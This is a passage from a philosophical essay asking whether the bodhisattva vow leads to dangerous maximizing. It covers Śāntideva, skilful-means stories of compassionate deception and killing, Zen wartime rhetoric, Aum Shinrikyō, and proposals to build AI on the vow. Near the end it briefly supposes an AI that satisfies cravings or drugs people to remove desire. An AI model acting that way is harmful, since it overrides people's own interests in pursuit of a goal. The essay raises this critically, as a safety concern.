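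The vow's goal covers an unlimited number of beings, but a Buddhist can answer that there is a limit to what one being can do for another. Verse 276 of the *Dhammapada*, a collection of the Buddha's sayings in the Pali Canon, reads "You yourselves must strive; the Buddhas only point the way" in Buddharakkhita's translation, *Maggavagga*. Craving and ignorance are in the mind of the person who suffers from them, so nobody can remove them by force, and a bodhisattva who forced people to meditate would probably make them resentful.

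This rules out some of the worst shortcuts, but a maximizer who accepted the verse could still try to point the way for as many beings as possible, perhaps by closing every school that taught anything else. The verse also limits only how a bodhisattva can bring about liberation. The vow covers other goods too, such as medicine for the sick, which people can impose on each other. An official, for example, can put a drug in the water supply without asking anyone.

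Non-attachment may change how an agent chooses or only how he feels, depending on what he is not attached to. A bodhisattva who does not cling to himself stops giving extra weight to his own comfort and reputation. This changes how he ranks actions, and it makes him a purer maximizer because those concerns no longer compete with his goal. A bodhisattva who does not cling to results may only be less distressed when he fails. Or he may choose differently, judging actions by whether they are fitting responses to the being in front of him rather than by their results. Śāntideva's advice to enjoy the work itself fits either reading of not clinging to results.

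A bodhisattva who does not cling to views is ready to revise his own forecasts, so he should be slower to hurt one person based on a guess that it would help a thousand others. However, Buddhists also warn against clinging to rules, so a bodhisattva who wanted to use force could tell himself that his reluctance was one more attachment to give up.

Payutto says equanimity applies when others can or should take responsibility for themselves. This is better evidence that non-attachment can change what people choose as well as how they feel. The parents who let a toddler stumble are making a different choice from parents who carry her. A maximizer could say that they are preventing worse falls later. But Payutto's "should" suggests that some things are the child's to do, regardless of how many falls result. If he means that, the premise about non-attachment is false for anyone with equanimity,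 though he does not give a rule for how far a helper may go.

A simpler objection to the remaining premise is that an agent can rank actions without always taking the highest-ranked one. A satisficer takes any action that is good enough. Someone who follows a rule discards the actions it forbids before comparing the rest.

### Two plans for a health officer

The following example is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. A district health officer has two ways to treat a painful disease. Under option A, she treats patients in her own district, where she has authority, and is certain to relieve 1,000 people. Under option B, she forges an emergency order and seizes control of the national medical service. She estimates a 0.9 chance that this will relieve 1,000,000 people and a 0.1 chance that the service will break down and harm 100,000. If harming one person cancels out relieving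 one, the expected benefit of B is:

0.9 × 1,000,000 − 0.1 × 100,000 = 890,000

| How the officer chooses | What she chooses |
|---|---|
| She wants the most relief and craves the credit for it | B |
| She wants the most relief and is calm about the outcome | B |
| She accepts any plan that she expects to relieve at least 1,000 people | A or B |
| She wants the most relief but has a rule against seizing control | A |

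The craving officer and the calm one differ mainly in how they react afterwards. If the service breaks down, the craving officer blames her staff and lies awake, while the calm one starts repairing it. The calm officer will probably make the better repair, which matters to the patients. But both officers forged the order and exposed the same 100,000 people to the same risk.

The satisficer is not much safer. Both plans meet her threshold, so she may pick B just because she thought of it first. She could demand more certainty, for instance a 95 percent chance of relieving at least 1,000 people. B fails that test now, but it will pass if she finds allies who raise its chance of success to 96 percent.

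Humility about the estimates is only a limited safeguard. A maximizer would still prefer B until its chance of success fell to about 9 percent. With the original odds, she would have to count each harm as about ninety times as important as each relief before she preferred A. An officer who holds her views loosely might still arrive at figures like these, because people who seize power tend to overrate their own plans and a failed seizure can do damage for decades. She would then refuse B because of those figures, and different figures would change her mind.

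A rule against seizing control excludes B before she compares any plans. She can still want to relieve as many people as possible and choose the best plan the rule allows. If her estimates are right, following the rule means an expected 889,000 fewer reliefs, and a Buddhist who defends the rule has to explain why anyone should accept that loss.

The bodhisattva's code may not contain such a rule. The ordinary precepts against lying and stealing seem to forbid forging an order and stealing a ministry. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics in Indian Buddhism*, Asaṅga thought a bodhisattva with the right motive could overthrow a wicked king or remove a corrupt temple administrator from office. An officer who believed that the head of the medical service was corrupt could cite him to support B.

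### Infinitely many beings

The officer has a finite number of patients. But if there are infinitely many suffering beings, infinitely many remain whether someone relieves a thousand or a million. Someone who ranked actions by how much they reduce the number still suffering would have to judge A, B and going home equally useless. In that sense, no finite action makes progress towards fulfilling the vow, so nobody can maximize that progress.

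The officer could instead count the beings she helps and ignore how many are left. This puts B ahead again. But an option with even a tiny chance of relieving infinitely many beings, and no comparable risk of harm, would have an infinite expected benefit, so it would outrank certain help for any finite number. A bodhisattva who expected to help infinitely many beings after becoming a buddha might then neglect every sick neighbor who slowed him down.

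A more modest principle avoids this: one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Treating one patient is then better than going home, however many other patients there are. The principle does not rank A against B, because B may harm people whom A would leave alone. An officer who had only this principle would have a reason to help, but no reason to prefer seizing control.

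This is close to treating the vow as a policy for responding to whoever needs help. It also fits Śāntideva's remark that the buddhas of the past perfected generosity although the world is still poor. But it would be risky to rest a defense of the vow on there being infinitely many beings, because Buddhists, as Lusthaus says, mostly left their number open. If the number is finite, each being freed leaves fewer to free, and a maximizer can rank actions by how many remain.

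### The debate over Buddhist ethics

Modern scholars have debated whether Buddhist ethics resembles a Western moral theory. Some think it is a form of consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an action right or wrong. Most consequentialists add that the right action is the one with the best consequences, so if this reading is correct, the critic's argument is hard to rebut.

Charles Goodman has developed the consequentialist reading in most detail. In *Consequentialism, Agent-Neutrality, and Mahāyāna Ethics* (Goodman 2013), he reads Śāntideva as an act-consequentialist, who judges each action by its results, and Asaṅga as a kind of rule-consequentialist, who judges rules by their results. His best evidence is a passage in Śāntideva's *Training Anthology*, which says that a bodhisattva is at fault if he fails, even for a moment, to work to stop all the present and future suffering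 of all beings and to bring about all their happiness. The bodhisattva is also at fault if he does not cause a small suffering to prevent a great one, or give up a small benefit for a greater one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the most natural interpretation of this passage is classical utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize the total balance of happiness over suffering, regardless of who experiences it. Śāntideva mentions no limits on the trade-offs and gives no weight to how happiness is distributed. In the *Bodhicaryāvatāra* he adds that even forbidden acts are permitted to a compassionate person who sees that they will be of benefit (5.84). The argument from ownerless suffering also supports this interpretation, since it implies that how much suffering matters doesn't depend on whose it is.

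Harris accepts that Śāntideva cares about consequences, but points out that nearly everyone does. A mother who takes away her son's video games to spare him greater suffering is a consequentialist only if she believes that nothing except consequences matters. Harris also thinks a person can care equally about everyone and still be under constraints. A father who loves all his children equally may have promised their grandfather to give an inheritance to only one of them.

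Harris then asks whether a bodhisattva should drastically set back one being's spiritual progress if this would spur countless others towards buddhahood. He knows of no Buddhist text that rules out a constraint against doing so. In his passage, Śāntideva recommends small harms for large gains and does not mention large harms. This is the best textual reply to the critic, but it is an argument from silence, since Śāntideva does not forbid large harms there either. He does find a bodhisattva at fault for even a moment's neglect, and such a bodhisattva might reasonably conclude that he had to weigh large harms too.

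Harris's further objection uses the philosopher Shelly Kagan's distinction between the factors that make an action right and the foundation that explains why those factors matter. Even if Śāntideva held that the right action is always the one with the best results for everyone, his reason might have been that results are all that matter, that a virtuous person would act this way, that a bodhisattva has promised to, or that helping others earns the most merit for oneself. The texts are compatible with all of these foundations.

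The distinction matters for classifying Śāntideva's ethics, but it offers little protection from a maximizer. A health officer who maximizes will seize the medical service whether she does so because she promised to or because she thinks only results count. A Buddhist needs Harris's point about constraints to answer the critic, because a constraint would change what the officer does, not only why she does it.

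Virtue ethicists start from the kind of person one should become. Damien Keown proposed reading Buddhism this way in 1992 and compared nirvana to Aristotle's *eudaimonia*, or flourishing. On his reading, Buddhist virtues are good because they lead to nirvana or are part of the awakened life. The comparison suits the Theravāda better than the Mahāyāna, which Keown interpreted as including a kind of consequentialism. In a debate with Goodman at Princeton, Amod Lele (2022) argued that Śāntideva was a eudaimonist, for whom living well is the basis of ethics.

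Śāntideva devotes much space to generosity, patience and zeal, which supports the virtue reading. But as Harris notes, consequentialists can value virtues too, because patient people tend to do more good. Mark Siderits combines the two ideas by suggesting that Buddhists should develop whatever character traits make beings happiest. Goodman has proposed that virtue is part of the welfare to be maximized, which raises the awkward question of how much happiness a given amount of virtue is worth.

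Buddhist beliefs about karma make it hard to choose between these readings. If actions meant to help others always bring happiness to the person who does them, the best action for the agent will nearly always be the best action for everyone, so a Buddhist author has little reason to say which aim is more basic. A case like B might separate the two aims, but only for a reader who doubts that karma will even out the results.

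Other scholars think no single theory fits. Barbra Clayton stresses the similarities with virtue ethics but concludes that Śāntideva was a pluralist who recognized several basic moral considerations. In *The Dalai Lama and the Nature of Buddhist Ethics*, Vélez de Cea (2013) challenges Goodman by applying Goodman's test to the Dalai Lama's ethics, which he considers a pluralistic form of virtue ethics. A pluralist officer could refuse B because it involves deceit, even if she agreed that it would do more good. But she could not work out from pluralism alone how much the deceit should count against a million cures.

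Jay Garfield doubts that classifying Buddhist ethics in Western terms is useful at all. He reads Śāntideva as describing how a person learns to see the world differently. An officer trained in this way might never see the medical service as something she could take, just as a decent guest does not consider going through the host's desk. This would be a real safeguard that did not depend on calculation. But we could not tell whether she saw things this way until she was in a position to seize something.

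Javier Hidalgo suggests that so many readings seem plausible because what a Buddhist ought to do depends on how far along the path he is. A beginner who still believes in a self has reason to work on his own character. An advanced practitioner sees all suffering as equally bad and tries to reduce it wherever it occurs, which is much closer to consequentialism. If Hidalgo is right, the people most willing to base decisions on total suffering are also the most accomplished, and this is safe only if nobody wrongly believes he is one of them.

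### How much the vow demands

Philosophers more often object that maximizing requires too much of the person doing it. Harris (2015), in *Demandingness, Well-Being and the Bodhisattva Path*, considers the version of this objection in which a moral theory requires people to sacrifice their own well-being unfairly. A monk who aims to become an arhat gives up family life, money and food after noon, but Buddhists think he benefits because the path ends his suffering. A bodhisattva postpones that release for countless lives. Śāntideva describes bodhisattvas who dive into Avīci "like swans into a pool of lotuses" (8.107). Avīci is a hell where fire burns its inhabitants for billions of years.

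Harris considers several responses to the demand. Peter Singer accepts that morality is very demanding and that most people will fall short. Śāntideva could not be content with this, since he wants everyone to become a buddha. Michael Slote allows an agent to do what is good enough instead of what is best, and Samuel Scheffler allows her to give her own interests extra weight. Harris thinks neither option is open to a Buddhist who regards the bodhisattva path as obligatory. The vow commits all of a person's resources and energy to awakening for the sake of all beings, so aiming at less would mean abandoning it.

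This counts against reading the bodhisattva as a satisficer. Asaṅga's code excuses a bodhisattva who is ill, and Śāntideva allows rest, but both allowances are compatible with maximizing over a long period, because an exhausted bodhisattva helps fewer beings.

Harris argues that Buddhist authors change the person who has to meet the demand, rather than reducing the demand. The philosopher Vasubandhu asked why anyone would work so hard for other people's welfare. He answered that bodhisattvas desire the welfare of others so strongly that it is their own welfare. A parent similarly does well when her child does well. Bodhisattvas have lost the habit of attachment to a self and acquired the habit of compassion. Harris concludes that the demands of the path should be judged from the position of an advanced disciple, close to becoming an arhat, who has almost lost the belief in a self. He compares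 this disciple to a former firefighter, who is no longer committed to rescuing people but would risk much less than most by entering a burning house. The disciple has not taken on the rescue of all beings, but would give up much less than an ordinary person by doing so.

Harris finds this strategy plausible in moderation. A cheerful volunteer may lose nothing by giving up a Sunday afternoon. The extreme version depends on two claims that many people would dispute. One is that losing the belief in a self prevents later regret about what one has given away. The other is that suffering so pervades family, career and art that nobody loses much by giving them up.

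Lele (2015), in *Does Śāntideva's theory make demands?*, replies that Śāntideva does not oblige anyone to become a bodhisattva but recommends the path as good for the person who takes it, so avoiding it is "not forbidden so much as unwise". This answers the complaint of someone who has not taken the vow and does not want to. It makes less difference to someone who has taken it, because she has the aim whether she adopted it as a duty or as good advice.

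Neither Harris's strategy nor Lele's reply protects other people from a bodhisattva whose plans are mistaken. Most helpers stop when they are tired, short of money or missing their children, which also limits the damage they can do if they are wrong. Bodhisattvas who become "oceans of joy when sentient beings are liberated" (8.108) have fewer such reasons to stop. Making the work painless solves the problem of demandingness by removing one of the ordinary checks on a maximizer.

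### The ruler with a painless weapon

The aim of ending suffering may be dangerous, however patiently someone pursues it. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) criticized Karl Popper's proposal that we should aim for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Using it would reduce suffering, because everyone now alive will otherwise suffer at least a little before dying. Anyone whose only principle is to minimize suffering would therefore have a duty to use it. According to Knutsson, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius used a similar argument against his own theory in 1955. Philosophers still discuss the argument, most recently Tabatabaei (2026) in *From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World*.

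Smart asked whether such a ruler would not be "truly the saviour of mankind", and of the animals too. That sounds uncomfortably like a bodhisattva. Using a weapon that killed every sentient being would seem to fulfill the vow at once.

A Buddhist can reply that the weapon would not end suffering. Beings who die without awakening are reborn, and on the traditional view they can awaken only as humans. Destroying the human race would leave them suffering with no way to awaken, so the vow itself gives a bodhisattva a reason not to do it. This reply depends on a belief in rebirth. Some modern teachers interpret the realms of rebirth as states of mind within a single life, and a reader who thinks death is the end cannot use the reply. It also leaves open what a bodhisattva should do with a stronger weapon that would prevent rebirth.

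Another reply is that the ruler is acting from craving for non-existence, which the Buddha counted among the causes of suffering. Someone who longs for a world with nobody in it only wants to escape suffering and has not understood it, like the disappointed lover in Payutto's example. This may well be true of many people attracted to the idea, but Smart's ruler does not need to long for anything. He could calculate the total and press the button without any disgust with life, as calmly as the officer who forged the order. The reply gives us a reason to distrust his motives, but it does not show that his calculation is wrong.

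The content of the vow gives a more direct answer. Śāntideva wants every being to have the happiness of a buddha, and in the *Training Anthology* he tells the bodhisattva to bring about happiness as well as to stop pain. If the ruler killed everyone, he would stop their pain but leave no one to become a buddha. Smart thought that including happiness made utilitarianism more plausible in such cases. But a maximizer who includes happiness still has to weigh it against suffering, and he might decide that the weapon was the lesser evil if he believed that only a few beings would ever awaken and the rest would suffer for aeons.

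A precept against killing would stop him if he kept it even when killing would reduce total suffering. Smart saw that Popper might appeal to a similar rule against tyranny, which Popper also opposed, since destroying the world without asking anyone is surely tyrannical. Smart answered that we oppose even benevolent tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, and no one would be left to suffer that misery after the weapon was used. A Buddhist who kept the precept only because killing usually increases suffering would have to give it up in this case too.

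## Deception and killing out of compassion

The precept against killing, which would have stopped Smart's ruler, is not absolute. Gray (2007) notes in *Compassionate Violence?* that several Mahāyāna scriptures permit killing in exceptional circumstances. In *On the auspiciousness of compassionate violence*, Jenkins (2011) finds the same permission in some of the most respected Mahāyāna philosophers, including Asaṅga, Candrakīrti and Śāntideva. They relied on skilful means (*upāya*), which is adapting teaching or conduct to what will help a being, even if that sometimes means breaking an ordinary rule. If non-attachment limits what a bodhisattva may do to people for their own good, the limit should appear in these cases.

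### The burning house

The most famous example of skilful means is a lie, or close to one. In *The Lotus Sutra*, a rich man's house catches fire while his children are playing inside. He warns them, but they don't know what a fire is and keep playing. He is strong enough to carry them out, but the house has only one narrow door and he fears that they will burn. So he tells them that there are carts outside, drawn by sheep, deer and oxen, and that they can have whichever they like. They rush out, and he gives each child a jeweled cart drawn by a white ox, far grander than any he had promised.

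The Buddha asks his disciple Śāriputra whether the father deceived the children. Śāriputra says no, and adds that it would not have been deception even if the father had given them no cart, because he was trying to save their lives. By Śāriputra's definition, what most people would call a justified lie is not a lie, so a bodhisattva who says something false for such a reason has broken no rule and has nothing to apologize for.

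The three carts stand for the paths of the arhat, the solitary buddha and the bodhisattva. The Buddha had taught these as separate paths, and he now reveals that all of them lead to buddhahood. Śāriputra was therefore misled like the children. He believed he had already reached nirvana, and he is overjoyed to learn that he was wrong. His reaction is the best evidence in the deception's favor, since he knows the truth and approves of what the Buddha did. The deception is also easier to defend because the father had little time, gave more than he promised and used no force. The Buddha emphasizes that the father was strong enough to use force but relied on skilful means, and says that he himself does the same.

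The comparison works less well for adults. The children can see the burning house as soon as they are outside, but a student may have to take a teacher's word for the danger all his life. The Buddha calls all sentient beings his children, and a teacher who thinks of his students this way can treat any disagreement as a sign that they have not noticed the fire. The same chapter describes the hells and diseases awaiting people who disparage the sutra, which is unlikely to encourage a student to say that he would rather have heard the truth.

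### The ship captain

In the *Upāyakauśalya Sūtra*, skilful means extends to killing. In *On Skillful Means*, an English translation of a Chinese version, the Buddha describes an earlier life as a captain named Great Compassion, who was taking five hundred merchants home with their treasure. A robber disguised as a merchant plans to murder the others and keep all the treasure. A sea god warns the captain in a dream and adds that the merchants are bodhisattvas certain to become buddhas, so murdering them would keep the robber in hell for as long as they need to complete the path.

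The ship has to wait seven days for a wind, and the captain spends them looking for a way to save both the merchants and the robber. He tells nobody, because he expects the merchants would kill the robber in hatred and suffer for it in their next lives. After seven days he decides that only the robber's death will save the merchants. He accepts that he may spend hundreds of thousands of aeons in hell, and kills the robber with a spear. The merchants get home safely and the robber goes to a heaven. The captain avoids hell and shortens his own stay in the cycle of rebirth by a hundred thousand aeons.

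The story justifies the killing by four conditions. A merchant who saw it happen could have confirmed very little about any of them.

| Condition | How the captain meets it | What a merchant could find out |
|---|---|---|
| He knows what the robber will do | A god tells him in a dream | That the captain reports a dream |
| He acts from compassion, for the robber too | The Buddha describes his thoughts | Whether he profited from the death |
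| He has no alternative | He thinks for a week and finds none | Whether anyone tried tying the robber up |
| He is ready to suffer in hell | The Buddha describes his thoughts | Nothing |

Compassion may be less important here than the phrase "compassionate killing" implies. Sobisch (2021), in *"Compassionate Killing" Revisited*, compares two versions of the sutra. In one, compassion leads the captain to intervene, but the last lines attribute his good outcome to skill in means alone. His merit came from the benefit he brought by protecting the merchants and sending the robber to a heaven. The other version adds that he will gladly endure hell, and it credits both compassion and skill. Sobisch suggests that "skillful killing" might be a better name. If he is right, the killer needs both good intentions and the ability to improve his victim's next life, which few people would claim to have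 and nobody could demonstrate.

The Buddha tells the story to explain why a thorn once pierced his foot. Twenty men were each planning a murder, so he made a thorn rise out of the ground, stepped on it, and announced that he was being punished for having speared a man in a past life. The twenty men confessed and gave up their plans. But the Buddha also says that he had no bad karma left to suffer for, and that the thorn was a skilful means. He prevented the murders by letting the men believe that the thorn was punishment for an earlier killing.

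### Asaṅga's permission

Asaṅga, whose code for bodhisattvas also contains the four defeats, turned the story into a general permission in his *Bodhisattvabhūmi*. In his example, a bodhisattva sees a thief about to murder many arhats, solitary buddhas and bodhisattvas for a trivial sum. The bodhisattva reflects that he may go to hell for killing the thief, but that this is better than letting the thief go there. He kills the thief with regret and only out of empathy. He then "becomes blameless and produces abundant merit", in Jenkins's translation. Asaṅga repeats this formula nine times when discussing offences that compassion can excuse.

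He also requires a good or at least neutral state of mind, but scholars disagree about whose. If it is the thief's, the bodhisattva must wait for a calm moment, because a man who dies in a murderous rage will have a bad rebirth. If it is the bodhisattva's, he must make sure he feels no hatred. Tsongkhapa thought only the second reading made sense.

Many modern scholars have read such killing as a lesser evil that still has bad consequences for the bodhisattva. Peter Harvey, for instance, took the thorn as one of them. Jenkins replies that the sutra explicitly denies this and suspects that an old mistranslation has misled people. In another story from the sutra, a celibate student sleeps with a woman who has threatened to kill herself if he refuses. An early English translation has him say that this set him back ten thousand ages, but the passage means that it brought him ten thousand ages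 closer to release.

Jenkins has found no clear case of a compassionate killer who suffers for the act. The closest he finds is in Bhāviveka, a sixth-century Madhyamaka philosopher, who compares reformed murderers in hell to a silk ball that bounces back up, untouched by the flames. Tibetan scholars today widely hold that a compassionate killer would spend a very short time in hell.

If this reading is correct, readiness to suffer is a poor safeguard. Jenkins describes a general pattern in Mahāyāna thought in which a bodhisattva escapes hell because he is willing to go there. But anyone who has read the sutra knows that the bodhisattva is spared, so a reader can tell himself that he accepts hell while expecting merit.

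Asaṅga's permission may still be narrower than a maximizer would want. He makes it a fault to hold back from harsh treatment that would benefit someone. But according to Tsongkhapa, the commentaries on Asaṅga only allow a bodhisattva to kill, without calling it a fault to refuse. A maximizer who thought the thief's death would do the most good would have to kill him.

Other authors apply the permission more broadly. Candrakīrti compares the captain to a doctor who amputates a finger after a snakebite, and to a hunter whose two sons are struggling at the edge of a cliff. The hunter cannot reach them, so he shoots one to keep both from falling. Ordinary people face choices like these, and Jenkins doubts that the authors had only saints in mind. A sutra of advice to kings holds that a ruler who goes to war to protect his people, after trying to avoid it, is blameless and earns great merit, even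 if he is not a bodhisattva.

Some texts also treat killing certain people as less serious. The *Mahāparinirvāṇa Sūtra* ranks killing an *icchantika*, a morally hopeless person, as a lesser wrong than killing an ant. It also allows a person with a pure motive to kill someone who persecutes Buddhists or derides the Mahāyāna. A reader could conclude that enemies of Buddhism may be killed, as the robber was.

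Candrakīrti recognized the danger, and in the same commentary he attacks a king who justifies violence as a way of keeping moral order. He says such acts do not harm bodhisattvas because they have controlled minds and compassionate intentions, but the king presumably believed that he had both as well.

### The smiling king

Commentators in the Pali tradition deny that compassionate killing is possible. Gethin (2004), in *Can Killing a Living Being Ever Be an Act of Compassion?*, explains their view through the Abhidhamma, the Theravāda system of classifying states of mind. A complete act of killing requires a living being, the knowledge that it is alive, an intention to kill it, an effort and a death. In their view, the intention always comes from hatred and delusion, and a painful feeling always accompanies it. They say that even a king who smiles as he orders a thief's execution feels aversion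 at the moment of decision, but so briefly, and so mixed with pleasure, that ordinary people do not notice it.

In a more difficult case from the monastic code, some monks felt sorry for a sick monk and praised death to him, and he died. The Buddha ruled that they had committed one of the four monastic offences called defeats. Damien Keown inferred that a good motive is not enough to make an act right. In his view, the monks were compassionate but wrongly aimed to destroy life, which is a basic good.

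Gethin objects that the commentary questions their compassion, since it says they wanted the man's death without realizing it. They may have felt compassion at first, but by the time they aimed at his death it had given way to aversion, which Gethin takes to be an unwillingness to face his suffering. The commentary advises monks in this situation to help the dying man let go of his attachments and practice mindfulness. In *On Compassionate Killing and the Abhidhamma's "Psychological Ethics"*, Keown (2016) defends his original reading and argues that the case reveals problems in the Abhidhamma's account of the mind.

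The Pali commentators and the writers who admire the captain both value non-attachment, but they disagree about what a person who has it will do. The commentators hold that people kill because they cannot bear something, perhaps another person's pain, so a person without aversion would have no reason to kill. In the captain's story, the killer no longer puts his own future first, so he lacks the fear of hell that would have stopped most people.

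The commentators' claim is hard to test, because if a woman says she felt only compassion when she had her old dog put down, they can always answer that her aversion was too brief to notice. Payutto's claim that despair always comes from craving has the same weakness. Gethin ends by asking anyone who believes they could kill from compassion whether they are sure. The question is good even for readers who reject the theory, since people often misread their own motives.

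The commentators' view also has a drawback, because the captain would have to find another way to save the merchants or let them die. The commentators had more faith than most modern readers in what kindness can achieve. In one of their stories, a doctor prescribes fresh hare's meat for a sick woman, and her young son Cakkana catches a hare but lets it go. He tells his mother truthfully that he has never intentionally killed anything, and she recovers at once. Anyone who shares the commentators' view but doubts such cures has to accept that patients like her will sometimes die.

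The strict view did not keep Theravāda authors from excusing war. In the *Mahāvaṃsa*, a Sri Lankan chronicle that Jenkins discusses, King Duṭṭhagāmaṇi is miserable after a bloody victory over the Tamils. Eight arhats fly in to comfort him and tell him that he has killed only one and a half people, because one of the dead had taken the precepts, another had only taken refuge in the Buddha, and the rest count as no more than animals.

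### Zen and Japan's wars

In July 1937, three weeks after full-scale war broke out between Japan and China, a federation of Japanese Buddhist sects called the Myōwa Kai issued a statement supporting the war. The federation said that Buddhist compassion now required "killing one in order that many may live". Brian Victoria, a Zen priest and historian, translates the statement in *Zen at War* (1997), along with many similar ones by Zen teachers. In 1939 the Zen master Harada Daiun Sogaku wrote that a soldier who simply marches or shoots when ordered to manifests the highest wisdom. Zen institutions also held services for victory and raised money for military aircraft. The Sōtō school, one of the two largest in Japanese Zen, published a statement of repentance in 1992.

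The Myōwa Kai adopted the captain's reasoning that killing one person can save many, but left out his conditions. The captain was trying to save the robber as well as the merchants, and the robber was about to commit murder, whereas a Chinese conscript was defending his own country. The captain also deliberated for a week, while Harada's soldier does not deliberate at all. He has been trained to act without thinking of himself, and he lets his officers decide whom to shoot.

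Victoria's most disputed charge concerns D. T. Suzuki, who did more than anyone else to make Zen known in the West. In *Zen and Japanese Culture*, which grew out of a book he published in 1938, Suzuki wrote that when a swordsman is forced to fight, the sword itself does the killing, as an act of mercy. Victoria reads this as a religious justification for Japanese militarism.

Kemmyō Taira Satō, a Shin Buddhist priest who had studied with Suzuki, replied in *D. T. Suzuki and the Question of War* (2008). He argued that Victoria had quoted selectively, that Suzuki was discussing the inner discipline of traditional swordsmen, not modern warfare, and that Suzuki's letters show misgivings about militarism. Victoria answered in 2010 and later drew attention to a 1941 article in which Suzuki urged readers of an army officers' journal to go straight ahead without hesitating.

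Satō gives good reasons to doubt that Suzuki was an enthusiast for the war, though the article for officers is hard to reconcile with that view. His defense of Suzuki does not apply to Harada or the Myōwa Kai. Suzuki described the general problem when he wrote that Zen could be found "wedded to anarchism or fascism, communism or democracy". If so, Zen training can make people act without hesitation, but they must learn elsewhere whether the action is right.

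### Aum Shinrikyō and *poa*

In Tibetan Buddhism, *phowa* is a practice for transferring a dying person's consciousness to a better rebirth. Asahara Shōkō, who founded the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyō in the 1980s, called it *poa*. He taught that an enlightened guru could benefit people who were accumulating bad karma by having them killed.

In *Religious Violence in Contemporary Japan* (2000), the scholar of religion Ian Reader traces how this teaching developed alongside the group's crimes. In 1988 a follower died during harsh ascetic training, and the leaders concealed his death. In February 1989 members killed Taguchi Shūji, who knew about the death and wanted to leave. That September, Asahara preached that killing an evildoer could benefit the person killed. About six weeks later, members murdered Sakamoto Tsutsumi, a lawyer who represented followers' families, along with his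 wife and infant son. The group released the nerve gas sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing more than a dozen and injuring thousands. Japan executed Asahara and twelve of his followers in July 2018.

The idea that a killer can do his victim a favor has some precedent in the captain's story, since the robber he kills goes to a heaven. Jenkins suggests that the story may be an early source for the later tantric belief that a compassionate killer can direct a victim's rebirth. But Aum's leaders ignored the captain's other conditions. Sakamoto was not about to murder anyone, and the group could have answered him in court. His death also protected the group from exposure, whereas the captain gained nothing in this life from killing the robber. The doctrine also looks like an excuse, because the group had already killed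 Taguchi when Asahara gave the September sermon.

### Misuse and how to detect it

A defender of skilful means can say that these people misused the doctrine, and judged by what the texts require, they did. Asaṅga requires that the killer feel regret and act only from empathy, and the captain kills one man as a last resort. Neither the invasion of China nor the murder of a lawyer and his baby comes close to meeting these conditions, and it would be unfair to read Asaṅga as approving of either.

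But the defense relies on facts that were much easier to establish afterwards. At the time, Asahara's followers had his word that he could see other people's karma, and he had taught them to treat their doubts as a failing. If an advanced being's compassion can look like cruelty to everyone else, then looking cruel no longer counts as evidence against an act, and an impostor can claim the exception as easily as a genuinely advanced being can.

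Any workable rule against killing has exceptions, but the captain's case is a problem because his only evidence is a dream, which no one else can examine. Many legal systems excuse killing in self-defense, but a court asks whether there was a weapon, whether the accused could have run away, and what a reasonable person would have believed. In Candrakīrti's example, others can also check the doctor's decision, since another doctor can examine the bite and the patient can usually say whether he wants to keep the finger.

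Some of the captain's conditions could be made easier to check. Investigators can ask whether a killer profited and whether he tried anything else first. They would also be suspicious of the captain's silence, which the sutra presents as a kindness to the merchants. He could have shown others his readiness to suffer by telling the merchants everything afterwards and offering to stand trial, but the sutra does not record him doing either.

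A Buddhist could believe that the captain acted rightly and still refuse to let anyone follow his example, because the same rule has to apply to the people who really have his knowledge, who must be extremely rare, and to those who wrongly believe they have it, who are fairly common. Someone who did have this knowledge would have to either let the robber live or break the rule and answer for it to people who had not had his dream.

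## Proposals to model AI on the bodhisattva

Some researchers would like to build an AI that takes something like the bodhisattva vow. Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, call the vow "a practical design principle" for creating new kinds of mind. Thomas Doctor works at a Buddhist institute in Kathmandu, and his co-author Michael Levin is a biologist who studies how cells cooperate to build a body. The researchers have no working system, only a theory that a mind becomes more intelligent by caring about more beings. If they are right, even engineers who care only about performance should want a compassionate AI.

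### Stress, care and intelligence

The theory depends on three definitions. Stress is the gap between the current state of things and the optimal one. Care is concern to relieve stress. Intelligence is the capacity to identify stress and work towards relieving it. A bacterium short of sugar is under stress in this sense, and shows a little intelligence when it swims towards more. The definitions don't require a brain, so they apply to a cell, a dog or a program. Engineers often train an AI system by reducing a number that measures how far its output is from what they wanted, and Doctor and colleagues treat this number as a kind of stress. They also recommend "stress" as a translation of *duḥkha*.

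Doctor and colleagues compare minds by the largest goals each can pursue. A bacterium can manage the sugar around it. A dog can care about more, but probably not about something that will happen a hundred miles away in two months. People can care about what happens after they die. Doctor and colleagues draw this range as a light cone, a diagram physicists use to show the places and times a signal from here and now could reach. Every agent has a physical light cone, which contains the states it could reach, and a care light cone, which contains the states it cares about, whether or not it can affect them. A chess player who has lost both rooks but still wants a checkmate that needs them cares about a position outside his physical cone.

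Most people's care cones are finite, even those of people who plan space travel for distant generations. Someone who takes the bodhisattva vow commits to every being, anywhere and at any time, so her care cone immediately becomes infinite. Her physical cone stays as small as before, and Doctor and colleagues accept that she would probably notice no change on the day she takes the vow. But they expect the vow to start a loop in which caring about more beings leads her to learn more, and by learning more she finds more problems to care about. The loop has no end, so she has to gladly accept one challenge after another.

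The argument is weakest in moving from care to intelligence. If intelligence is a capacity to relieve stress, taking the vow does not itself increase it. A nurse who takes the vow can treat nothing the next day that she couldn't treat before. Her wider aim may lead her to study medicine, or it may overwhelm her, so whether the vow makes people more capable is an empirical question. The same is true for AI, and it matters for safety because the theory seems to imply that capable systems will also be caring. If capability does not guarantee care, an AI could be very good at relieving its own stress without caring about anyone else's.

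Doctor and colleagues also describe stress in two ways that Buddhists would want to keep separate. They usually mean the gap between the current state and the optimal one, but at one point they mean the gap between the current state and the desired one. For a smoker without cigarettes, a packet would relieve the second kind of stress, but Payutto would say that it feeds his craving. An AI that relieved this kind of stress could satisfy everyone's cravings, or drug people so that they stopped wanting anything. To avoid both, it would need to know which state is optimal for someone, and the definition does not specify this.

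### The tyrant and the demon

Doctor and colleagues imagine a tyrant who vows to subjugate everyone in time and space for his own pleasure. They argue that this vow is quite narrow, although it seems to cover as much as the bodhisattva's, because it serves one person's wishes. People mostly wish for the same things, such as pleasure, wealth and health, and once the tyrant has them, he has no need to know anything more about his subjects. A bodhisattva, by contrast, has to find out what each of infinitely many beings needs.

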